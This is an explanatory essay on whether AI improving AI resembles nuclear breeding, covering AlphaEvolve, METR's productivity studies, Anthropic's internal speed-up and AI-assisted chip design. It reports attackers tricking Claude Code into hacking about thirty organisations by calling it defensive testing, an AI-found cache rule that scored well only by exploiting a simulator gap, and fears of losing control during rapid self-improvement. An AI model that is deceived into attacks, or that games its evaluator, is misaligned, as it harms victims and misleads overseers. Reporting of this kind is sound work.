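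A runaway lead requires a loop that speeds up and a leader that can keep its advance from others. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a reason to doubt that a leader could do this. He thinks security at the leading companies is so weak that a very powerful system they held back would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. If he is right, a runaway lead might last only until then. His main fear, though, is that people will lose control of the AI during rapid self-improvement, whichever company or country owns it. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

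There are two separate arguments that AI's ability to make stronger AI makes it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One depends on a lead that nobody can copy or steal, and the other depends on control over AI systems failing as they improve, so each needs its own evidence.

Both routes usually assume that the loop accelerates sharply, but informed people disagree about whether it will. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI more competent than any human expert, at about 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the answer matters much. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he points out that AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that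 had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an explosion. Steady progress at this rate might be dangerous enough. If Smith is right, opponents of control need to do more than show that the loop will not accelerate sharply.

Harris and Raskin want AI companies to slow down together. They do not conclude that governments should lock AI up as they lock up plutonium. Raskin fears that giving everyone powerful AI would bring catastrophes, and that confining it to a few companies or governments would bring permanent surveillance states. In their 2023 talk, they compared releasing AI to the public with testing nuclear weapons above ground, which most nuclear states eventually stopped doing.

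### Breeder reactors and test explosions

The nuclear half of the slogan is not strictly true, because a breeder reactor makes more fissile material than it consumes. A plutonium atom releases almost three neutrons on average when it splits, and one of them has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 that absorbs one of the other neutrons becomes plutonium within days, so the total stock grows if this happens more than once for each plutonium atom used up. Engineers therefore surround the core with a blanket of uranium-238. They usually cool the core with liquid sodium, because water would slow the neutrons, and plutonium is less likely to split when it absorbs a slow neutron.

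Suppose a large breeder reactor uses up a tonne of fissile material in a year and makes 1.2 tonnes. The surplus of 200 kilograms would be enough for about 25 bombs, by the IAEA's rule of thumb of eight kilograms of plutonium per bomb. The loop is real and dangerous, but a second reactor of the same size might need four tonnes of fissile material to start, which the first would take twenty years to supply.

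More plutonium does not speed up the breeding process. The new plutonium is no better than the old, a second reactor breeds no faster than the first, and the number of neutrons released by each fission limits breeding however much plutonium there is. Between rounds, people have to dissolve intensely radioactive fuel, extract the plutonium and build another reactor. Plutonium put into bombs is no longer available for breeding. Breeders have also been expensive and troublesome in practice, and France closed its largest, Superphénix, in the late 1990s.

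Test explosions are a closer parallel to AI, because they yield information. The United States carried out more than a thousand of them. Instruments recorded how evenly a bomb's core was squeezed and how much of it split, and designers used the results to make later warheads smaller and more powerful. The plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki weighed about four and a half tonnes. The W88, an American missile warhead of the late 1980s, weighs less than a tenth as much and releases about twenty times the energy.

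A better warhead could not make physicists or their computers any quicker at analysing the next test. The gains from testing also had limits. Splitting a kilogram of plutonium completely releases about as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT, and no design can get more out of it. Governments had bombs as large as they had any use for long before designers reached such limits. After 1992, American designers turned from explosive tests to computer simulation, which shows that people with computers, rather than the bombs themselves, had been doing the design work.

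An AI system can help build its successor by proposing a training method, writing the code, running the experiment on a small model and reading the results. A better system may do each of these better. The experiments are also cheaper and more private than a nuclear test, which seismometers in other countries can detect. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research suits automation because researchers can check progress against objective measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Cindy Wu raised the main objection in a reply on X, where she said that most of the work is finding measures that capture general ability and that a system can't game. Patel answers that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation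 and turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

Wu's objection is a reason to expect uneven gains from the loop, fast where results are easy to check and slow where they are hard to check. Physical inputs will also slow the loop, because experiments need chips and chip factories take years to build. This physical part is more like a breeder reactor than AI's admirers and critics tend to admit, while the part that runs on algorithms has no close nuclear counterpart.

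### When the design is the attack

Cyberattacks are a problem for the opposite slogan, that AI is only a tool. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith writes that an AI chatbot could only teach someone to do harm, while AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can do the harm for them. He imagines an angry teenager who tells an agent to design a lethal virus and find a laboratory that will make it and mail him a sample. Agents could also crash cars or send false warnings of attack to military units. Smith thinks governments have not regulated agents as weapons mostly because nobody has used them that way yet.

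That was already out of date when he wrote it in 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had persuaded the agent that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. A small number of the break-ins succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented login details that didn't work. The agent was a flawed weapon, but it was more than a tool because it did most of the attacking itself.

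With software, there is almost no step between a design and the finished product. The plans for a bomb are useless without fissile material, but a program that breaks into a computer is both the plan and the weapon, and it needs only a target. AI is effective at improving AI for the same reason, since a better training algorithm is ready to use as soon as someone writes it down. Smith's virus falls between the bomb and the program because a laboratory still has to make it, which gives someone a chance to refuse the order.

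Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI is not a weapon therefore holds for AI as a whole but not for some of its uses. Smith doesn't think this settles how to regulate AI. People can drive a car into a crowd, but governments still let them own cars because banning them would badly hurt the economy. But he thinks it unreasonable to expect any state to leave a weapon stronger than its own army in private hands, and he sides with Ben Thompson against Patel on that point.

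A compromise would be to treat AI's dangerous abilities as weapons and the rest as ordinary technology. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described a similar approach to the journalist Derek Thompson, in which companies would work with governments to find and remove a model's dangerous abilities, including those useful for biological weapons. Thompson summarized this as meaning that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of the technology that are like nuclear weapons.

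Removing a dangerous ability from a model may work for biological weapons, since few people have a legitimate need for a recipe for a deadlier virus. It is much harder for hacking, because defenders need the same ability as intruders. When Anthropic's Mythos model proved exceptionally good at hacking in 2026, the company did not remove the ability. According to Raskin, it gave the model to about 40 companies so that they could start repairing critical systems before anyone else could attack them.

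## How much does AI already speed up the design of algorithms and software?

The best-documented case of AI improving the software that trains AI is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini language models to rewrite programs, and engineers have used it on the code that trains Gemini. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works and what it had achieved by then.

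### How AlphaEvolve works

A person supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also supplies an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score, such as how quickly it finished. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps, often thousands of times:

1. It picks a program from its database, plus a few other good ones as examples.
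2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores and any background the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes a change by giving a passage of the code and a replacement for it.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change, and the evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores and become starting points for later rounds.

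*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model producing mutations and the evaluator selecting which survive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that when researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption, only correct, high-ranking programs went back into the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that work differently from the leaders, because a search that only improves its current best program can get stuck.

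Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. Results were worse when the language model got the same starting program every time, and when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model. The second finding matters for the design loop because a better language model improves AlphaEvolve, which can then make the next language model cheaper to train.

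### Why the score has to be reliable

Language models often propose code that is broken or slow. In AlphaEvolve this does little harm, because the evaluator runs every candidate and gives bad ones low scores. Without an automatic score, a person would have to judge thousands of programs, so AlphaEvolve can't take on problems that need manual experiments.

The score also has to measure the right thing, because the search favors whatever raises it. Suppose an engineer wants a faster program for sorting lists and scores candidates only on speed. A program that returns the list unsorted would score highest because it skips the work of sorting.

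Google's engineers guarded against this in several ways. In one case, AlphaEvolve could change only how a program divided up its work, so the answers stayed correct whatever it tried. The engineers scored candidates on half of their inputs and kept the other half for a final test, to make sure that the winner also worked on inputs that had not been used to choose it. In another case, they compared each candidate's output with the original program's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

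Working out how to score solutions can take longer than searching for them. Google DeepMind's team set up most of its AlphaEvolve experiments on open mathematics problems within hours, since mathematicians can define exactly what counts as a better answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists with messier problems spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An engineering director at the software company JetBrains describes the same division of labour between people and AI in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026): "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

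### What AlphaEvolve has saved

The result most relevant to AI training is a faster kernel, a small program that does one heavily repeated calculation on a particular chip. This kernel multiplies grids of numbers too large for the chip's fastest memory, so it cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the chip's details. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days instead of several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

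AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 percent. Attention is the calculation by which a language model weighs each word against the others. AlphaEvolve did this by editing low-level instructions that another program had already optimised and that engineers rarely edit by hand. The kernel came from a model in use, so the speedup made that model cheaper to run. Novikov and colleagues don't report attention's share of the running time, so readers can't calculate the total saving from their paper.

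AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory wastes its remaining processors, because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that favours machines on which a job would use similar shares of the free processors and the free memory. The formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and fix it.

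A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system was now used regularly, including in designing Google's chips. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It had also cut the extra writing to storage in Spanner, one of Google's main databases, by 20 percent, and suggested ways to make software take up nearly 9 percent less space. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

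Some outside companies have had much bigger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google had already spent years tuning. Google also chose which successes to announce, so they are a better guide to what AlphaEvolve can do on a suitable problem than to what it does on a typical one.

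The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### Why a 23 percent speed-up saved only 1 percent

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81 percent, of its original time, a saving of 19 percent. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1 percent, the kernel originally took 1/19 of the run, or about 5 percent.

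If the run took 100 days, the kernel originally accounted for 5.3 of them, and AlphaEvolve cut this to 4.3. A kernel twice as fast as the original would have saved about 2.7 days. One that took no time at all would have saved 5.3 days, leaving nearly 95.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. Google could speed up other parts too, but it would take 69 separate savings of 1 percent to halve the training time. The work was still worthwhile, because 1 percent of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is worth millions.

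A better training method is not subject to the same limit, because it can reduce the total amount of calculation. AlphaEvolve can search for such methods if the evaluator trains a small model with each candidate and tests the result. But each score then takes far more computing time, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whether such gains become self-sustaining depends on how much harder each one is to find than the last. The growth models discussed later address this question.

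### Algorithms that people had not found

By late 2026, general-purpose models were finding new algorithms without a loop like AlphaEvolve's. That November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one for the minimum spanning tree problem, which researchers have worked on since the 1920s. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all.

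A simple way to find the cheapest network connecting every town is to sort the links by price and go through them from the cheapest, skipping any that joins two towns already connected. But sorting takes more than twice as long when the number of links doubles. In a linear-time algorithm, the time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois trace the attempts to find one. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan published an algorithm that makes random choices, so it runs in linear time on average but not on every run. In 2000 Chazelle came very close to linear time without random choices. His algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of links multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly.

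Khanna and colleagues removed that last factor. They wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the result on the blog Shtetl-Optimized.

The practical gain is close to nothing, because the inverse Ackermann function is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, according to Cristian in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*. The older algorithm may also have been just as fast, up to a constant factor. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. If the new algorithm, like theirs, relies only on comparing prices, then theirs always ran in linear time, and only the proof was missing for 24 years.

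Such results have become common. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on spanning trees for data spread over many machines, credits discussions with GPT-6 Astra for the ideas behind two of its theorems. According to Port's article for the Estonian public broadcaster, *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic published a similar study within hours. The hypothesis, which most computer scientists had assumed to be true for about 25 years, is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Port's example of such a puzzle is a guest list on which some people will come only if others do, or don't.

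AI can therefore produce new ideas about algorithms, including some that specialists had missed for decades. But none of these results concerns the training of AI, which lacks the kind of check that made them possible. A proof settles whether a spanning tree algorithm is correct and how fast it is, whereas researchers, with a few exceptions, can find out whether a training method is better only by training a model with it.

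### A faster task

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and a smaller but growing share elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code alone made about 4 percent of all changes saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. These shares don't measure how much faster the work goes, because a programmer may need as long to check the AI's code as to write it, and AI also writes a good deal of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

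In early 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled trial of how AI affects coding speed. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. They mostly used models from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation, which later models have surpassed.

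METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both results were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. A few such tasks would have raised the average noticeably. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found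 a saving of about 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks the developers had expected AI to help with most.

The slowdown of early 2025 has almost certainly ended, but this kind of trial can no longer measure how AI affects speed now, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it gets better.

### A faster project

If writing code takes up a third of a project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project takes seven-ninths of the original time, a saving of 22 percent. Amdahl's law applies to software teams as well as to kernels, because someone still has to decide what the program should do, review the code and test it. Dubach, who surveys the evidence on these limits, sees more value in tools that help overloaded reviewers than in tools that give them more code to review. Dubach also cites DORA, a research programme on software teams that has linked AI use to both more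 software delivered and less stable software.

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks much faster. A researcher who can now have a dashboard built in an hour may order several, even if none of them matters much. AI then appears to have saved an enormous amount of time compared with building them by hand, but the research has hardly advanced. METR therefore distinguishes the time AI saves on tasks people would have done anyway, the time it saves on tasks they choose once they have it, and the change in the value of what they produce.

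METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents estimated that a year earlier AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, and they expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

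### Faster progress

AI companies could write code faster without improving their models any faster, because progress also depends on which ideas researchers choose to test and how long the experiments take. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up model development as a whole. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more sources of error, was that progress had become roughly 2 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

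METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR acknowledges that outsiders have to rely on its judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that number.

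The estimate depends heavily on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The estimate also exceeded some informed forecasts, including that of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

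Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures can be right only if AI speeds up about half of the work behind progress and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, at its old pace. In that case, even if the first half took no time at all, progress could not go much beyond 1.9 times its old speed until AI took over some of the other half. But METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, which suggests that much of the gap comes from staff overestimating their gains, as the programmers in its trial did.

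The doubling also rests on benchmarks, which cover work that is easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models for the tests themselves. Epoch AI, the research group where all three work, tried to get closer to real work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models met about 65 percent of the requirements. A November round included newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are almost level on Epoch's benchmark index.

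In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for automated research. AlphaEvolve can use a model whose ideas are mostly bad because its evaluator filters them out, but a model that judges its own research has no such filter and may keep the bad ideas.

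Epoch tested publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff had stronger ones. People at Anthropic also still directed the research and could discard the AI's weaker ideas. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called GPT-6 Astra the "Automated AI Research Intern" he wanted. That description fits Epoch's finding that AI can do a great deal of work but needs someone else to judge it. People may not be needed as judges for long. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that even public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

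## How much does AI speed up the design and manufacture of chips?

Better training software still needs chips to run on, and AI companies now use AI to design those too. A chip goes through six stages. It starts as an architecture, a plan of how many processing units the chip will have, how much memory they share and how data moves between them. Engineers then write a circuit description, code that specifies what every part of the circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. Layout turns that code into physical positions for billions of transistors and the wires between them. Checking comes next, because a mistake that reaches the factory can cause months of delay and cost millions of dollars. Sending the finished files to the factory is called tape-out. Fabrication then prints the circuits on silicon, and packaging joins the finished chip to its memory and outside connections.

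AI now does some of the work in all four design stages. It has done far less for fabrication and packaging.

### Choosing an architecture

People still decide the overall plan of a chip, but AI can invent some of its parts. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, used AlphaEvolve to design rules for a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. When the cache is full, each new item has to replace an old one, and a good rule discards the item the processor will go longest without needing. Researchers have held competitions for such rules since 2010, and a new winner typically gains 1 to 3 percent.

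ArchAgent tests each rule for discarding data in a simulated processor and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock tick. On recordings of programs from Google's data centres, it took two days to find a rule that was 5.3 percent faster than the best earlier one. On SPEC 2006, a much older set of test programs, a separate run took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. These gains can't be added together because they are for different programs. Specialists had spent years on SPEC and much less time on the Google programs. On the Google programs, the best rule for SPEC was slower than discarding whatever had gone unused for longest. AI may therefore gain most, at first, in the parts of a chip that nobody has had time to tune.

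Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent worked three to five times faster than the people who developed earlier rules. People still chose the problem, supplied the previous best rule as a starting point, and checked that the result would fit on a real chip. The checking mattered because one early rule seemed to beat the previous best by 3 to 4 percent only through a gap in the simulator. The simulated chip saved time by losing data it should have written to main memory, which would make a real chip useless.

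### Writing the circuit

Language models write circuit descriptions much as they write other software. Nvidia trains models on its own circuit code and engineering documents, which the companies that sell design software have no access to, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. AI also helps turn engineers' informal instructions into a form that design software accepts. The chip design researcher Igor Markov says in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that this step used to take a couple of days for the metal lines that carry power across a chip and now takes a couple of hours. An engineer still has to check the output.

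Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), runs the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so efficient that Google built it into its next TPU. So Gemini is already helping to design the kind of chip it runs on, but Google did not say how much the circuit saves. The team had described a more modest change in 2025, which removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google's ordinary design software found the same saving at a later step.

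### Arranging the blocks

Chip designers position the largest blocks, many of them memory, before filling the space between them with smaller parts. Poor placement makes the wires longer, so signals arrive later and use more power. There are roughly 10^298 ways to arrange a hundred blocks in a thousand possible positions, too many for any computer to try.

AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, learns to place blocks by trial and reward. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to a game:

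1. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. A neural network picks each position.
2. Once every block has a position, a program scores the layout. Short wires raise the score, and areas crowded with parts or wires lower it.
3. AlphaChip adjusts the network so that it is more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores, and begins again.

The program can also practise on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one. The score has to be an estimate because the real wires don't exist until later. For a wire between two blocks, the program adds the horizontal and vertical distances, so blocks three millimetres apart horizontally and four vertically count as seven millimetres apart.

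### The dispute over AlphaChip

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip needed under six hours to produce layouts as good as, or better than, those that took engineers months. They also claimed that it beat simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but occasionally accepts a bad change to avoid getting stuck.

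Other researchers soon disputed the result. A second team at Google improved the annealing program and found that it beat AlphaChip. In 2022 Google refused to let the team publish, saying the data did not support the conclusions. In February 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, posted its attempt to reproduce the method. Google had not released all the code, so the group rebuilt the missing pieces. In its tests on public chip designs, annealing and commercial software from Cadence both did better than AlphaChip. The expert who had praised the work in a Nature commentary retracted the commentary.

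Markov (2024) combined the two studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and was slower. He also objected that AlphaChip had relied on starting positions from commercial software and that the Nature paper did not mention this.

In September 2023, Nature added a note to the paper warning readers that its claims were in question, and it began a second review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the researchers. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote the journal as finding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov wrote that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns.

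Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. The group had not first trained it on other chips, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. It had also used a twentieth as many of the programs that collect experience, stopped the training too early and tested on older chip technology. They also cite Google's own use of AlphaChip, which supplied 10 layouts for one TPU, 15 for the next and 25 for Trillium, the one after that. They add that Markov had co-written the unpublished Google study and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither.

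The San Diego group then repeated its tests with the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google had since released. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with evidence up to late 2025) added seven-nanometre designs and doubled the recommended amount of training. Annealing still scored better in six of nine cases, though AlphaChip did better in six of nine on one measure of whether signals arrive on time. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. On one design, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing. The starting positions made little difference.

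Cheng and colleagues also found that the score is a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality, which is a problem for any method that relies on the score, including annealing.

The new tests weaken the 2021 claim considerably, because they meet most of the objections and the group has published its code. They don't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's own chips, where it can be trained on blocks similar to the one it has to place. Google has not published those designs, so outsiders can't check. AlphaChip also does only part of the layout. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* reported that Google used it for a limited set of blocks and that people still did most of the work.

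### Commercial tools and checking

Most chip companies buy their AI from the firms that sell them EDA software. Engineers set targets for speed, power and area, and the software tries many combinations of settings, guided by the results of earlier runs. Synopsys, which sells a tool called DSO.ai, reports that customers have used it to send more than 100 designs to production, more than triple their productivity and cut their chips' power use by 25 percent in the best case.

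Checking chip designs takes up a large share of engineers' time, and AI agents now help by running the tools themselves. An agent reads an error report, changes the design, starts another simulation and repeats this until the design meets its targets. Markov, a critic of AlphaChip, is most optimistic about agents that manage the whole process, for example by abandoning a run that is bound to fail.

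*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes how this works for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio and whose design has long been hard to automate. Agents write programs that generate the circuit and its layout, then run the factory's rule checks and read the results. People set the specification, look at images of the layout at agreed points and send back short comments.

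Small teams benefit most from AI in chip design. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, took a chip from scratch to tape-out in five weeks, with formal checks of each layer of the design. The chip went to a community shuttle, a service that lets many small designs share one production run. Chips like this are tiny compared with a data-centre processor, but a few years earlier this project would have needed a team of experts.

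### A chip that OpenAI's models helped to design

The clearest case of AI contributing to a large commercial chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) announced in June with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI designed it for inference (running finished models) and says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out. This usually takes two to three years for such a chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast.

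According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), people designed the architecture of the Jalapeño chip, while AI explored ways of building it, shortened the rounds of design and checking, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware reports the figures OpenAI presented at the Hot Chips conference. Compared with human designs, one multiplier improved by 56 percent and two other circuits by 21 and 10 percent, while the matrix units, which do most of the computation, took up 10 percent less area. OpenAI did not specify the exact conditions of these comparisons.

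It is unclear how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule, because nobody designed the same chip without it. Shan and colleagues think the speed shows that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit a strong team, a large budget and pragmatic decisions. Broadcom also brought long experience.

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it chose for comparison, which used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Jalapeño will compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, found that it did more work per megawatt than Rubin and about as much per dollar.

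OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which better chips lead to better models and more revenue, which then pays for better chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026), but it can still speed up AI research by making it cheaper to run the agents that write code and carry out experiments.

### Redwood and Ricursive

In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for robots and other small devices, and said that AI had designed almost all of it. Two people wrote the specification. The company's AI system then generated and checked the design in under two weeks, according to Buntz (2026) in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*. The system also wrote the chip's basic software.

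Redwood has not reached tape-out. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new design. Architect Labs projects that a version made by Samsung would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, on about 47 percent less power. The comparison uses measurements of Nvidia's product and a model of Redwood. Nvidia plans to release a successor with twice the performance in the first half of 2027. The analyst Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Investors including Jeff Dean have put $24 million into Architect Labs, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*.

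Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded another start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, in late 2025. Goldie says its ultimate aim is "to use AI to design its own silicon substrate", according to Silicon Valley Daily, which reports that the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

Ricursive lays out a whole chip at once, whereas engineers normally divide it into dozens of blocks. Goldie argues that if designing a chip took a week instead of a year or two, a company could make a special chip for every use rather than having to be very selective. By October 2026 Ricursive had announced no new contracts with manufacturers or production dates, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

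### What the factory adds

OpenAI taped out its Jalapeño chip in November 2025. By late August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had worked with real chips for only three months, so the first samples took about six months to arrive. Shan and colleagues report that production will increase during 2027 and that most of the chips will come at the end of that year, about 25 months after tape-out.

Nine months of design plus these 25 months makes 34 months. With the usual two to three years of design, the same chip would have taken 49 to 61 months, so the fast design saved 15 to 27 months. Even faster design can save at most another nine months, even if an AI system designs the whole chip overnight. AI may also shorten the testing and revision of the chip, which take up some of the 25 months, but much of the rest depends on machines and factory space.

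A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC began building its first one in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. ASML delivers only about fifty extreme ultraviolet machines a year. The makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor in its package, also have to build factories to make much more of it. AI helps a little with manufacturing, but the machines still have to be built. Novikov and colleagues report that the start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of how light prints circuit patterns several times faster.

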